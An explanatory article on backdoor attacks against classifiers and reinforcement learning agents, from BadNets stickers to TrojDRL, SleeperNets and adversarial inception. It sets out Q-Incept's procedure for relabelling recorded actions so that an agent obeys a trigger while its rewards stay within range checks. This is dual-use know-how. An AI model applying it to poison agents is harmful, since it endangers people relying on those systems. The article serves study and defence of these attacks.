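# Adversarial inception and physical-world backdoor attacks on learned agents and perception systems

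## What a backdoor is and how an agent learns from experience

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour hidden inside a trained machine-learning model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger might be a patch of pixels, a sticker on a road sign or a manoeuvre by another car. When the trigger is absent, the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into fixed categories. They later found that backdoors are also possible in agents, which are programs that take a series of actions and learn from the results.

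### Stickers on stop signs

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the scenario that later researchers still start from. A user who cannot afford to train a large neural network pays somebody else to do it. The user fixes the network's architecture, hands over labelled training pictures, and gets back a set of weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Before accepting the weights, the user checks the network's accuracy on pictures the trainer has never had. A dishonest trainer must find weights that pass this check but make the network misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. The weights must also fit the architecture the user asked for, so the trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger.

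An attacker copies some of the training pictures, draws the trigger on the copies, gives them a wrong label, and adds them to the training set. A network that fits this enlarged set has to learn that a stop sign is a stop sign and that a stop sign with a yellow square on it is a speed-limit sign. A backdoor planted this way in a fixed training set is usually called a data-poisoning trojan. Mislabelling is common but not essential. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes a backdoor planted by altering images without changing their labels.

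Gu and colleagues first tested their attack on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They then moved to 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The aim was to make the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

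| Network | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages barely changed, so all three poisoned networks would probably have passed a user's check of the averages alone. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs (middle column) fell by 3.6 to 12 points, so a user who checked each class separately would have had a better chance of noticing a problem.

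The stickers in the training pictures were all added digitally, scaled to the size of the sign but not tilted to match its angle. To test a real sticker, the experimenters put an ordinary yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A physical trigger, meaning a real object picked up by the sensor, had activated a backdoor planted with image editing. This was a single photograph, so it doesn't show how often the attack works at other distances or in other light.

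The backdoor survived partial retraining too. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean pictures and 61.6% of pictures with the trigger. The 25% drop they highlight comes from a strengthened version, in which they multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20. This also somewhat lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

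### Learning by driving

A classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, whereas a reinforcement learning agent produces its own examples by acting and is not given the right answers.

A toy car drives along a straight road. At each step, its software receives a state, here the camera image, and picks an action, either driving forward or turning right. The environment, which may be a simulator or a real road, returns a reward and a new state. The reward is 1 for each step that leaves the car on the road and 0 for a step that takes it off, which ends the episode. The policy gives each action a probability in each state, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes these probabilities. The states, actions, rewards, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a discount factor together make up a Markov decision process.

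The discount factor, γ, sets how much future rewards count. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, and the return is the sum of all future rewards after this discounting. With γ = 0.9, a car that stays on the road for three steps and then leaves it has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while a car that never leaves has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

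The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the half-trained car drives forward with probability 0.8 and turns right with probability 0.2. Turning right ends the episode, so its Q-value is 0. Let V be the value of being on the road, which is the average of the two Q-values weighted by these probabilities. Then V = 0.8 × (1 + 0.9V), which gives V ≈ 2.86, and driving forward has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 2.86 ≈ 3.57. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus V, so driving forward has an advantage of about 0.71 and turning right has an advantage of about −2.86. Many algorithms work by making actions with a positive advantage more likely.

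Two algorithms come up again and again in the work on backdoored agents:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, alternates between collecting fresh experience and updating the policy, and removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion per update. With the limit at 20%, one of their settings, the car's 0.8 for driving forward has nothing to gain from going past 0.96 in one round.
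- Deep Q-Networks (DQN) trains a network to estimate Q-values, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

PPO and DQN both learn from a stored record of steps, each holding a state, an action and a reward. PPO discards each batch of steps after using it, while DQN keeps steps in a large memory, called the replay buffer, and reuses them for much longer. Because the algorithm learns only from this record, if someone changes an action from "forward" to "turn right" before the update, the algorithm will credit the turn with the return that driving forward earned. Adversarial inception is an attack based on this kind of edit.

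### Measuring the attacker's two aims

The attacker wants the model to misbehave when the trigger is present and to perform as well as before when it is absent. For a classifier, the attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that get the attacker's label, and normal performance is accuracy on clean images. Both can be compared with the results of a model trained on clean data. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues aimed for any wrong label on any sign. The yellow square cut the accuracy of the network trained on clean data from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the poisoned network's accuracy fell to 1.3%. The backdoor therefore caused most of the poisoned network's errors, but the square would have caused some without it.

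An attacker who backdoors an agent usually picks a target action, such as turning right, and wants the agent to take it in every state where the trigger appears. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) defines attack success as the probability that the poisoned policy gives to the target action when the trigger is present, averaged over states. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) describes how to measure this by running an ordinary episode, adding the trigger to every observation in it, and recording the probability of the target action each time.

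This measure scores each moment separately, so it doesn't show whether one swerve is enough to wreck the car or whether the attacker must keep the trigger in view for a while. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed to be the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents. To capture how long the trigger must last, they added a count of consecutive triggered states until the agent loses a life in a video game. They also counted how often an unpoisoned agent takes the target action anyway. Without that comparison, a high success rate for "do nothing" would mean little in a game where doing nothing is often fine.

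When the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, no agent will match the target exactly. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the distance between the target action and the action the agent takes. Unlike with a success rate, a lower score is better for the attacker.

Researchers measure an agent's normal performance by its benign return, the total reward it earns on its intended task when no trigger is present. They compare this with the return of an agent trained the same way without poisoning. If the poisoned car stays on the road as long as the clean one, they call the attack stealthy. This is a narrow sense of the word because it doesn't cover whether an engineer reading the training logs would notice anything odd.

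Attackers also try to keep the poisoning rate low, meaning the share of training examples or training steps that carry the trigger. These rates are not directly comparable between classifiers and agents, because a tiny percentage of an agent's training steps can still be a large number. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues reported that the attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. Kiourti and colleagues needed to poison only 0.025% of training steps, but their agents trained for 80 million steps. That amounts to 20,000 poisoned steps, more than twice the number of pictures in the whole traffic-sign dataset.

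### What changes, who can change it, and what sets it off

Backdoor attacks vary in three separate ways: what the attacker alters during training, what access that takes, and how the trigger appears later. Descriptions of an attack tend to blend the three.

Against a classifier, the attacker typically edits pictures and labels. An agent has no labels, so the attacker puts the trigger into some of its observations and then tampers with something else. In Kiourti and colleagues' version of reward poisoning, a car in training would receive +1 for turning right when the trigger is visible and −1 for any other action. They also tried overriding the agent's choice, which would make the car actually turn right and receive any resulting penalty. Adversarial inception changes the action only in the record, after the drive is over, so the car never makes the turn. A malicious simulator leaves both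 rewards and records alone and changes how the simulated world responds to the agent.

Attackers differ in how much of the training process they can access. Kiourti and colleagues distinguish a strong attacker, such as a hired training firm, who can change states, actions and rewards, from a weak attacker, who has tampered with the training environment and can change only states and rewards. Some real attackers may have even less access. In their work on simulators, Rathbun and colleagues note that common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take in an action and return a state, while the user's own code computes the reward. A dishonest developer of such a simulator can therefore neither see nor change the rewards.

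The literature also distinguishes attackers by when they interfere with training. Suppose the attacker wants the car to turn right whenever a yellow sign stands by the road. An inner-loop attacker interferes while the car is driving. At each step, this attacker decides whether to put the sign into the camera image, sees which action the policy picks, and immediately changes the reward, without knowing where the car will be ten steps later. An outer-loop attacker waits for the episode to end, reads the complete record, and edits selected steps before the learning algorithm uses them. The advantage of waiting is that this attacker knows which actions turned out well.

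Rathbun and colleagues have compared the access an outer-loop attacker needs with that of two different kinds of inner-loop attacker. Their 2024 paper, SleeperNets, argues that an outer-loop attack needs no more access than an inner-loop attack that changes rewards during driving, because that attacker must already be inside the training system. It adds that such break-ins are common, citing 5,175 server breaches in Verizon's 2024 report, but that figure counts breaches in general, and none of them need have affected a training run. Their 2026 paper on simulators describes the outer-loop attacker as the more intrusive one, often needing malware that can reach the memory of the victim's machine. The inner-loop attacker in that comparison only publishes a simulator and waits for people to download it, so the two papers are compatible. The terms "inner" and "outer" describe when the attacker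 acts, and are a poor guide to how much access the attacker has to the victim's systems.

In many experiments, the trigger is an edit to the digital input, such as the 3×3 patch of pixels that Kiourti and colleagues placed in the corner of a game screen. Rathbun and colleagues tested inception with a 6×6 checkerboard for image-based tasks. For a simulated robot car and a network-defence task, they appended a true-or-false value to the observation and set it to 1 on poisoned steps. This was a sound experimental choice because it ensured that no natural state could be mistaken for a triggered one. But no object placed on a road could set that value. An attacker would need access to the deployed car's software, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to crash the car.

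A physical trigger is easier for the attacker to use during an attack but harder for the backdoor to recognise, because a real sticker or worn object appears to the camera at different angles and in different light. The trigger can also be another agent's behaviour, such as how a nearby car moves. A 100% success rate with an appended flag is good evidence about the poisoning method, but little evidence about whether a sticker would work in rain or poor light.

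### Attacks that leave training alone

A sticker can fool a model that has no backdoor. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the image classifier VGG16 labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Nobody had tampered with VGG16. They had designed the sticker by taking already trained classifiers and searching by computer for a pattern that pushes the label towards "toaster", on average, across many images and random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch. A plain picture of a toaster, used as a control, worked much less well.

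Someone making an adversarial patch has to use whatever pattern the existing model is weak against, and the result tends to be conspicuous. An attacker planting a backdoor can instead choose an object as ordinary as a Post-it note and train the model to react to it. An investigator can tell the two apart by showing the same object to a model trained on clean data. The toaster patch may well still work, since Brown and colleagues optimised a single patch against five models at once, but the Post-it should do little more than hide part of the sign. Retraining from scratch on clean data therefore removes a backdoor but leaves the model vulnerable to patches.

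Agents also face attacks at test time, after training has finished. An attacker who had no access to a driving agent's training can still feed it false sensor readings, alter its surroundings or override its steering.

Adversarial inception is a backdoor attack, and the paper that introduced it describes it as manipulating the agent's training data. BadNets also manipulates training data, so any claim that inception is something other than a data-poisoning trojan needs an argument. On the surface, the two attacks look much alike. In both, the attacker puts a trigger into an input and replaces the entry stored with it, which is a label in BadNets and a recorded action in inception. Inception most resembles BadNets in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset of past experience. The SleeperNets paper (Rathbun et al.) notes that an outer-loop attacker in this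 setting would only have to edit that dataset.

The best candidate for a real difference between replacing a label and replacing a recorded action is the effect on the learner. Ordinary training pushes a classifier towards whatever label comes with a picture, but a recorded action's effect on the policy depends on the return that follows it in the record. If an attacker changes "forward" to "turn right" on a step that led to a long, safe drive, the car learns to turn right when it meets the trigger. If the step led to a crash, the car instead learns to avoid turning right, which is the action the attacker wanted.

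## Poisoning an agent's rewards: TrojDRL and SleeperNets

Before adversarial inception, attackers backdoored reinforcement learning agents mainly by falsifying their rewards. TrojDRL (2019) gives the same bonus or penalty on every triggered step, while SleeperNets (2024) calculates a separate reward for each. Newer attacks use both as baselines and are easiest to understand as responses to their shortcomings.

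### A fixed bonus and a fixed penalty

TrojDRL is an inner-loop attack that adds the trigger at regular intervals during training and replaces the reward on those steps. If δ(s) is the state s with the trigger added and a⁺ is the target action, the new reward is

R(δ(s), a) = +c if a = a⁺, and −c otherwise.

Kiourti and colleagues set c to 1. Because c is the same in every state, this is known as fixed (or static) reward poisoning.

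The attacked algorithm trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good each state is. If triggered states gave high rewards whatever the agent did, the second network would learn to predict a high return from them, and the target action would have little advantage over the alternatives. The penalty of −1 for every other action keeps that estimate low.

In tests on six Atari games, the poisoned agents took the target action on 99% to 100% of triggered steps. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle. With the trigger constantly on screen, an agent trained on clean data lasted 723 steps on average before losing a life, while poisoned agents lasted 24 to 26 steps, roughly the time between one hit of the ball and the next. Without the trigger, poisoned agents lasted about as long as the clean agent.

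But a bonus of 1 is only enough if the target action doesn't reduce later rewards by much. The toy car from the previous section earns 1 for every step on the road, so with γ = 0.9 a car that never leaves the road has a return of 10. Suppose the trigger appears so rarely that later triggered steps can be ignored. When the car sees the trigger, turning right earns c and ends the episode, for a return of c. Driving forward earns −c now and 0.9 × 10 = 9 later, for a return of 9 − c. With c = 1, turning right returns 1 and driving forward returns 8, so the car learns to ignore the trigger. The attacker needs c to be above 4.5, or above 49.5 if γ = 0.99.

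In general, the gap of 2c between bonus and penalty has to exceed the discounted future return lost by taking the target action. In Breakout that loss is small. Rathbun and colleagues suggested in their 2025 paper on inception that this makes the game so easy to poison, since a player can often stand still for several steps without consequence.

### Why forcing the action doesn't help much

In the stronger version of TrojDRL, the attacker also overrides the agent's choice of action, forcing the target action on half of the triggered steps and some other action on the other half. The agent therefore experiences both the bonus and the penalty many times, even if its own policy would rarely have chosen the target action.

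The 2025 inception paper models this kind of forcing as a change to the policy π in triggered states:

π⁺(a | δ(s)) = ρ · 1[a = a⁺] + (1 − ρ) · π(a | δ(s)).

Here ρ is the probability that the attacker steps in, and 1[a = a⁺] equals 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The attack changes how often the agent takes each action but not what happens afterwards, so an action has the same Q-value whether the agent or the attacker chose it. If the attacker forces the toy car to turn right a thousand times, the car leaves the road a thousand times and learns very accurately that turning right has a value of 1, while driving forward still has a value of 8. Rathbun and colleagues prove this with a small two-action task.

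Forcing the target action can still speed up learning when that action is already the better choice and the agent hasn't tried it enough. But forcing made little difference in the Breakout results, where agents poisoned with forced actions lasted 24 steps under the trigger and agents poisoned through observations and rewards alone lasted 26.

### What fixed rewards can't do

In their 2024 paper, Rathbun and colleagues gave the first formal analysis of fixed reward poisoning. They built two small tasks, one for each of the attacker's aims.

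In the first task, the agent doesn't learn the backdoor. The target action gives a reward of c and nothing more. The other action gives an immediate penalty of c but leads to a state where the agent can survive indefinitely and receive c on every step. The paper calculates that the other action is better whenever γ is above 0.5, as it is in nearly all practical training. The proof shows that for every constant there is some task where the backdoor fails, but that task may be different for each constant. An attacker who knows the task well can often choose a c that is large enough, as with the toy car.

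The second task shows how a large constant c can reduce the agent's benign return. The agent can reach a finish line by a fast route or a slow one, and without poisoning the fast route is better. An agent that has learned the backdoor collects a bonus of c on every triggered step, so a longer route means more bonuses. In the paper's example, the slow route becomes better once γ exceeds 1 − β, where β is the poisoning rate. With β at 0.5%, γ must exceed 0.995. But the example assumes that the reward for finishing is no larger than a single bonus. If c is much larger than the task's own rewards, the slow route becomes better at lower values of γ too.

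An attacker using fixed rewards therefore needs a constant large enough to make the target action worthwhile but small enough not to distort the rest of the task, and such a constant may not exist.

### Rewards that cancel the future

SleeperNets removes the need to guess. On a triggered step, the attacker sets the reward to

R′(δ(s), a, s′) = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′),

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is its value under the current policy. This is dynamic reward poisoning. The Q-value of an action is its reward plus γV(s′), so the two value terms cancel, leaving 1 for the target action and 0 for everything else. It no longer matters what the action leads to. If the toy car sees the trigger and drives forward, it receives 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9 and then goes on to earn a discounted 9, for a total of 0. If it turns right, it receives 1 and the episode ends.

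This creates a new problem for the attacker. A triggered state is now worth at most 1, while the same state without the trigger might be worth 10. The agent would learn to avoid any action that tends to lead to a triggered state, and its ordinary driving would get worse. The attacker therefore also changes the reward on the step before:

R′(s, a, δ(s′)) = R(s, a, s′) − γV(δ(s′)) + γV(s′).

This makes up the difference, so the agent's earlier choices look exactly as good as they would without the trigger. For a toy car that has fully learned the backdoor, the reward on the previous step is 1 − 0.9 + 9 = 9.1.

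Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about a task altered in this way:

- A policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it takes the target action there with probability 1. The value of a triggered state turns out to equal the probability of the target action, so maximising one maximises the other.
- A policy is optimal in ordinary states of the altered task if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

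An agent that learns an optimal policy for the altered task will therefore have the backdoor and still perform the original task as well as an unpoisoned agent, whatever that task is. This guarantee assumes that no natural state contains the trigger, that the attacker knows V exactly, and that training reaches an optimal policy. Deep reinforcement learning often doesn't reach one, so the theorems give a reason to expect the attack to work but don't guarantee that it will in a given training run.

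In practice, the attacker doesn't know V and estimates it from the rewards recorded in the episode. This is why SleeperNets needs an outer-loop attacker, who can see the whole episode. The attacker picks steps at random, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each one, pastes the trigger into the stored observation, and rewrites the reward on that step and the one before. Each sum is a noisy estimate of V but is correct on average. The working version also has two settings. A constant c replaces the 1 and 0 with +c and −c, and a weight α between 0 and 1 scales the value term. With α = 0, the reward on the triggered step is the same as TrojDRL's, but the attacker still corrects the step before.

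### Results on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with TrojDRL and with BadRL, a 2023 attack by Cui and colleagues that poisons only the states where the target action would do the most harm. They used TrojDRL without forced actions and BadRL with a hand-made trigger, which brought both closer to the access that SleeperNets needs. BadRL still needed more access, because its attacker must have full access to the victim's task to train the network that picks those states. All the victims trained with PPO. The tasks were two Atari games, a racing game, a motorway merge, a robot car, and a simulated Bitcoin trader. The target actions included merging into the wrong lane and betting everything on a fall in price during a Bitcoin boom.

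In the table, return is the poisoned agent's benign return as a share of a clean agent's, capped at 100%.

| Task | Maximum poisoning rate | SleeperNets: success | TrojDRL: success | BadRL: success | SleeperNets: return | TrojDRL: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% | 81.3% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% | 26.6% |
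| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% | 100% |

As the theory predicts, TrojDRL does well on the Atari games and on Bitcoin trading, where the agent can undo a bad trade the next day, but much worse on Highway Merge, where merging at the wrong moment can cause a collision.

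Car Racing shows the trade-off most clearly. With c = 5, TrojDRL kept 96.2% of the clean return but succeeded only 18.1% of the time. With c = 10, success rose to 73.0% but the return fell to 26.6%. The value term also matters most on this task. SleeperNets succeeded about 23% of the time with α = 0 and 97% to 100% with α = 1. On Highway Merge with c = 40, TrojDRL reached 57.2%, while SleeperNets reached 100% even with α = 0. The value term can't explain that gap, so some of the improvement must come from other parts of the method, such as the correction to the previous step.

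These figures somewhat favor SleeperNets. Each entry is the best setting found for that attack, averaged over three training runs, and SleeperNets was generally tried with six combinations of α and c, while the others were tried with two values of c. The differences in return are also less certain than those in success. On Safety Car, the standard deviation of the return was 25 percentage points for SleeperNets and 31 for TrojDRL, so the gap between 96.5% and 81.3% could easily be chance. The gap in success on Highway Merge is much harder to attribute to chance. SleeperNets passed 95% success with a poisoning rate of 0.25%, while TrojDRL needed 2.5% to get above 90% and lost 11% of its return.

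SleeperNets could also pause poisoning while the backdoor was working perfectly and resume if it weakened. This lowered the actual poisoning rate to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on Bitcoin trading.

### Rewards outside the task's range

The toy car normally earns 0 or 1 per step, so anyone who looked at its rewards under SleeperNets would notice the −9 and the 9.1.

Rathbun and colleagues acknowledged the main limitation of SleeperNets in 2024. The falsified rewards can grow without bound, so a victim who scans for outliers may find them. In their 2025 paper on inception, they measured the problem on Q*bert, where natural rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without restrictions, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards from about −5 to +6.

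TrojDRL has the same problem when its constant c is large. Kiourti and colleagues advised attackers to stay within the normal range of rewards, and their own bonus and penalty did so because they scaled rewards to between −1 and 1. But that choice of c is too weak for harder tasks. The TrojDRL result on Highway Merge used c = 40, while agents in the 2025 experiments on the same task earned about 15 over an entire episode.

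The simplest defence is a range check, which flags any step whose reward is outside the range the task can produce. Unpoisoned rewards never fall outside that range, so the check raises no false alarms if the victim knows the range. Rathbun and colleagues point out that it would catch both attacks in their examples.

Many training programs also clip rewards, replacing any value outside a set range with the nearest value inside it, usually to keep learning stable. Clipping the toy car's rewards to between 0 and 1 turns the −9 into 0. Driving forward past the trigger is then worth 9 again and turning right is worth 1, which removes the backdoor. Both attacks lost much of their success on Q*bert when the 2025 paper enforced such limits. But clipping only helps if it happens after the attacker's edit. An outer-loop attacker could change the stored record after the program has clipped it, so the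 victim would need to check rewards again just before the update.

The 2025 inception attack is designed to keep every falsified reward within the range the task itself produces. The attacker still works from the outer loop, as in SleeperNets, but can no longer give the agent a reward large enough to outweigh a bad outcome, so the attacker changes which action is recorded as leading to a good outcome. The 2026 simulator attack doesn't change the rewards at all.

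## How adversarial inception works

In the inception attack that Rathbun and colleagues presented in 2025, the attacker waits for an episode to end, then looks for a step where the agent did well. The attacker pastes the trigger into the stored observation for that step and replaces the stored action with the target action. The agent then learns from a record in which taking the target action when the trigger was visible led to a good outcome.

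For the toy car, the edited record shows a yellow sign beside the road, a right turn, and then a long, safe drive. No car could produce this record, but PPO and DQN don't check whether an action could have caused what followed. On a real road, nobody swaps the action, so the car sees a yellow sign, turns right and leaves the road. In a summary for general readers, Rathbun and colleagues give the example of a camera-equipped robot that accelerates whenever it sees a particular QR code, whatever the consequences.

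TrojDRL's forced actions teach the agent the true cost of the target action, whereas inception keeps that cost out of the record.

### A task with two actions

*Adversarial Inception for Bounded Backdoor Poisoning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, uses a very small task to show why altering rewards alone isn't enough. The agent begins in a state called Start and has two actions. The good action gives no immediate reward but leads to a state called Prosper, where the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step. The target action gives no reward and ends the episode.

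The good action's return is therefore γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9.

Rewards in this task are always 0 or 1, so an attacker who stays within those limits can't raise the target action's reward above 1 or lower the good action's reward below 0. When the agent sees the trigger in Start, the target action is worth 1 and the good action is still worth 9, because almost all of the good action's value comes from rewards on later steps, which the attacker hasn't changed.

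The attack can only work if the agent discounts future rewards heavily, with γ below one half. The good action's value, γ/(1 − γ), is then less than the other action's value of 1. The two actions tie when γ is one half, and the good action is better when γ is higher.

Under inception, the target action gets both the extra reward and the good action's future rewards, so with γ = 0.9 it is worth 1 + 9 = 10. The good action is still worth 9, so the agent does best by taking the target action.

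| Discount factor γ | Good action | Target action, reward poisoning within limits | Target action, inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 100 |

Inception succeeds at every discount factor, but always by a margin of 1. At γ = 0.99, the agent has to distinguish a value of 100 from one of 99, and a neural network's estimates could easily be off by more than 1. The practical version of the attack doesn't rely on this margin alone.

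### The altered task

To generalize beyond one small example, Rathbun and colleagues describe an altered version of the victim's task. The attacker changes what happens after a triggered state, the reward on the triggered step, and the reward on the step before. An agent that learns to do well in this altered task will also have the backdoor.

In a normal state, the environment responds to the agent's actions as usual, except that with probability β the next state has the trigger in it. In a triggered state, the environment responds to a substitute action, which a function φ picks:

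φ(s_p, a, π) = the action with the highest Q-value in the same state without the trigger, if a = a⁺; otherwise a.

Here s_p is the triggered state, a is the action the agent chose, a⁺ is the target action and π is the agent's current policy. If the toy car chooses to turn right when it sees the sign, the environment moves it forward. Any other choice has its usual result. The "best" action is the best one given the agent's current policy, so the altered task shifts a little as the agent learns.

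On the triggered step, the attacker also adds a bonus for the target action or a penalty for any other. Let L and U be the lowest and highest rewards the task can pay, r the reward the step would normally have earned, and r̂ the reward on the step before. The new reward is

τ = min[r + (r̂ − L)/γ, U] if a = a⁺, and τ = max[r − (U − r̂)/γ, L] otherwise.

The min and max keep the new reward within the limits. The terms containing r̂ are needed because the attacker must also correct the previous reward. Without this correction, a bonus would make triggered states more valuable than the same states without the trigger, and the agent might seek them out. The attacker therefore offsets the bonus one step earlier by adding γ times the expected value of r − τ to the previous reward. The factor γ is needed because the agent discounts the bonus by one more step than the deduction.

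The previous reward must also stay within the limits, which restricts how much the attacker can deduct from it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the previous step earned 0.5. The attacker can deduct at most 0.5, so with γ = 0.9 the bonus can be at most 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The attacker compensates for a penalty by raising the previous reward, so the penalty can't exceed (U − r̂)/γ.

SleeperNets also corrects the previous reward, but its correction has to make up for the whole future return. Inception leaves a good future return in place, so its correction only has to offset a small bonus or penalty.

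Under the formula for τ, the attacker in the two-action example can add the full bonus of 1 at γ = 0.9 only if the previous reward was at least 0.9. If the previous reward was 0, the attacker has nothing to deduct and can't add any bonus, so both actions are worth 9 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. The paper's value of 10 therefore assumes a previous reward of at least 0.9.

### Why the target action comes out on top

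The first theorem about the altered task is that the target action has the highest Q-value in every triggered state, whatever the agent's policy.

The proof compares the target action with any alternative. The target action leads to the same outcome as the best available action, plus a bonus of zero or more. The alternative leads to an outcome that is no better, minus a penalty of zero or more. So the alternative can't be worth more than the target action.

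Because this holds for every policy, the altered task favours the backdoor from the start of training, even before the agent performs well. But the proof shows only that the target action is at least as good as the others. When the attacker can't add a bonus or penalty, as in the case above, an agent could ignore the trigger and still be optimal. The matching theorem for SleeperNets is stronger, since it shows that an optimal policy must take the target action with probability 1.

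### Why normal performance survives

The second theorem is that a policy is optimal in the normal states of the altered task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. An agent that learns an optimal policy for the altered task therefore performs the original task as well as an agent without a backdoor.

Rathbun and colleagues get there through two smaller results:

- A policy that is optimal in the altered task has the same value in both tasks. It takes the target action when it sees the trigger, and the environment then responds as if it had taken the best action. An optimal policy would have taken that best action anyway if the trigger hadn't been there. The correction to the previous reward cancels the bonus, so the trigger makes no difference to how much the policy earns.
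- No policy has a lower value in the altered task than in the original one. If the attacker changed only the rewards, the corrections would cancel those changes and the values would be equal. Replacing the target action with the best action can only raise the value from there.

Suppose policy A is optimal in the altered task, but policy B has a higher value in the original task. The second result implies that B's value in the altered task is at least as high as in the original. The first implies that A has the same value in both. B would then beat A in the altered task too, contradicting the assumption that A is optimal there. Conversely, a policy that is optimal in the original task is also optimal in the altered one. Its value is at least as high there, and no policy can do better, because even the best policy in the altered task has only the value it would have in the original.

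The proof of the second result has a gap because it treats a policy as if it acted the same way with and without the trigger. If the toy car has a third action, turning left off the road, a policy can drive forward normally but turn left whenever it sees the yellow sign. This policy earns 10 in the original task, where the attacker never inserts the sign, but less in the altered task, where the car eventually sees the sign and leaves the road. The correction doesn't help because it covers only the change in reward, not the effect of leaving the road.

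This is not a serious problem for the theorem. The argument still works if each policy takes the target action in triggered states, and by the first theorem an optimal agent can always do so. But a policy that is optimal in the original task isn't automatically optimal in the altered one, because it must also take the target action when the trigger appears.

### Q-Incept

An attacker who edits records after an episode can't build this altered task, because that would require knowing the best action in every triggered state and changing how the environment responds while the agent is acting. Q-Incept, the practical version of the attack, instead finds recorded steps where the agent chose well and relabels them with the target action.

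To find these steps, the attacker trains a separate DQN network on the agent's ordinary, unpoisoned experience. The network gives an estimate Q̂ of how good each action is in each state, and the attacker uses it to score every step:

F(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − (average Q̂ over the states and actions the agent is likely to meet).

The score is positive if the step was better than average and negative if it was worse. The average depends on how often the agent takes each action. The attacker estimates this using softmax, a standard formula that gives higher probabilities to actions with higher estimated values, instead of reading it from the agent's policy.

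After each episode, the attacker goes through the following procedure:

1. Update the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, L̂ and Û, and treat these as the limits.
2. Pick a share β of the steps at random. A step's chance of selection is proportional to e^|F|, so very good and very bad steps are the most likely picks, but any step can come up.
3. Add the trigger to the stored observation of each chosen step.
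4. If the step's score is positive, replace the stored action with the target action.
5. Set the step's reward to Û if the stored action is now the target action, and to L̂ if it isn't.
6. Subtract γ times the change in reward from the reward on the previous step. If the result falls outside the limits, move it to the nearest limit.

The victim's algorithm then learns from the edited record as usual. Because L̂ and Û come from rewards the task actually produced, they can't fall outside its true range. A victim who checks only the range of the rewards will therefore never detect Q-Incept, even though the attacker didn't know the range at the start.

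The attacker wants bad steps as well as good ones because bad steps teach the agent to avoid alternatives to the target action. If the car turned left and went off the road, the attacker adds the yellow sign and keeps "turn left" as the action. The car learns that turning left near a yellow sign leads to a bad result. In the experiments, the attacker typically changed the action on about half of the poisoned steps. In CAGE-2, a task about defending a computer network, this share rose from about 50% to about 87% during training. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that good and bad actions differed more in value in this task, and that the agent chose good actions increasingly often.

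### One step, before and after

Suppose the toy car earns only 0.5 on a step that leaves one wheel on the gravel at the edge of the road. It earns 1 on step 6, touches the gravel on step 7, and drives safely from step 8 onwards. With γ = 0.9, the return from step 8 is 10. The smallest and largest rewards so far are 0 and 1. The estimate Q̂ is above average for step 7, and the attacker picks that step.

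| | Observation | Action | Reward | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 6, before | Road | Forward | 1 | 9.55 |
| Step 6, after | Road | Forward | 0.55 | 9.55 |
| Step 7, before | Road | Forward | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Step 7, after | Road and yellow sign | Turn right | 1 | 10 |

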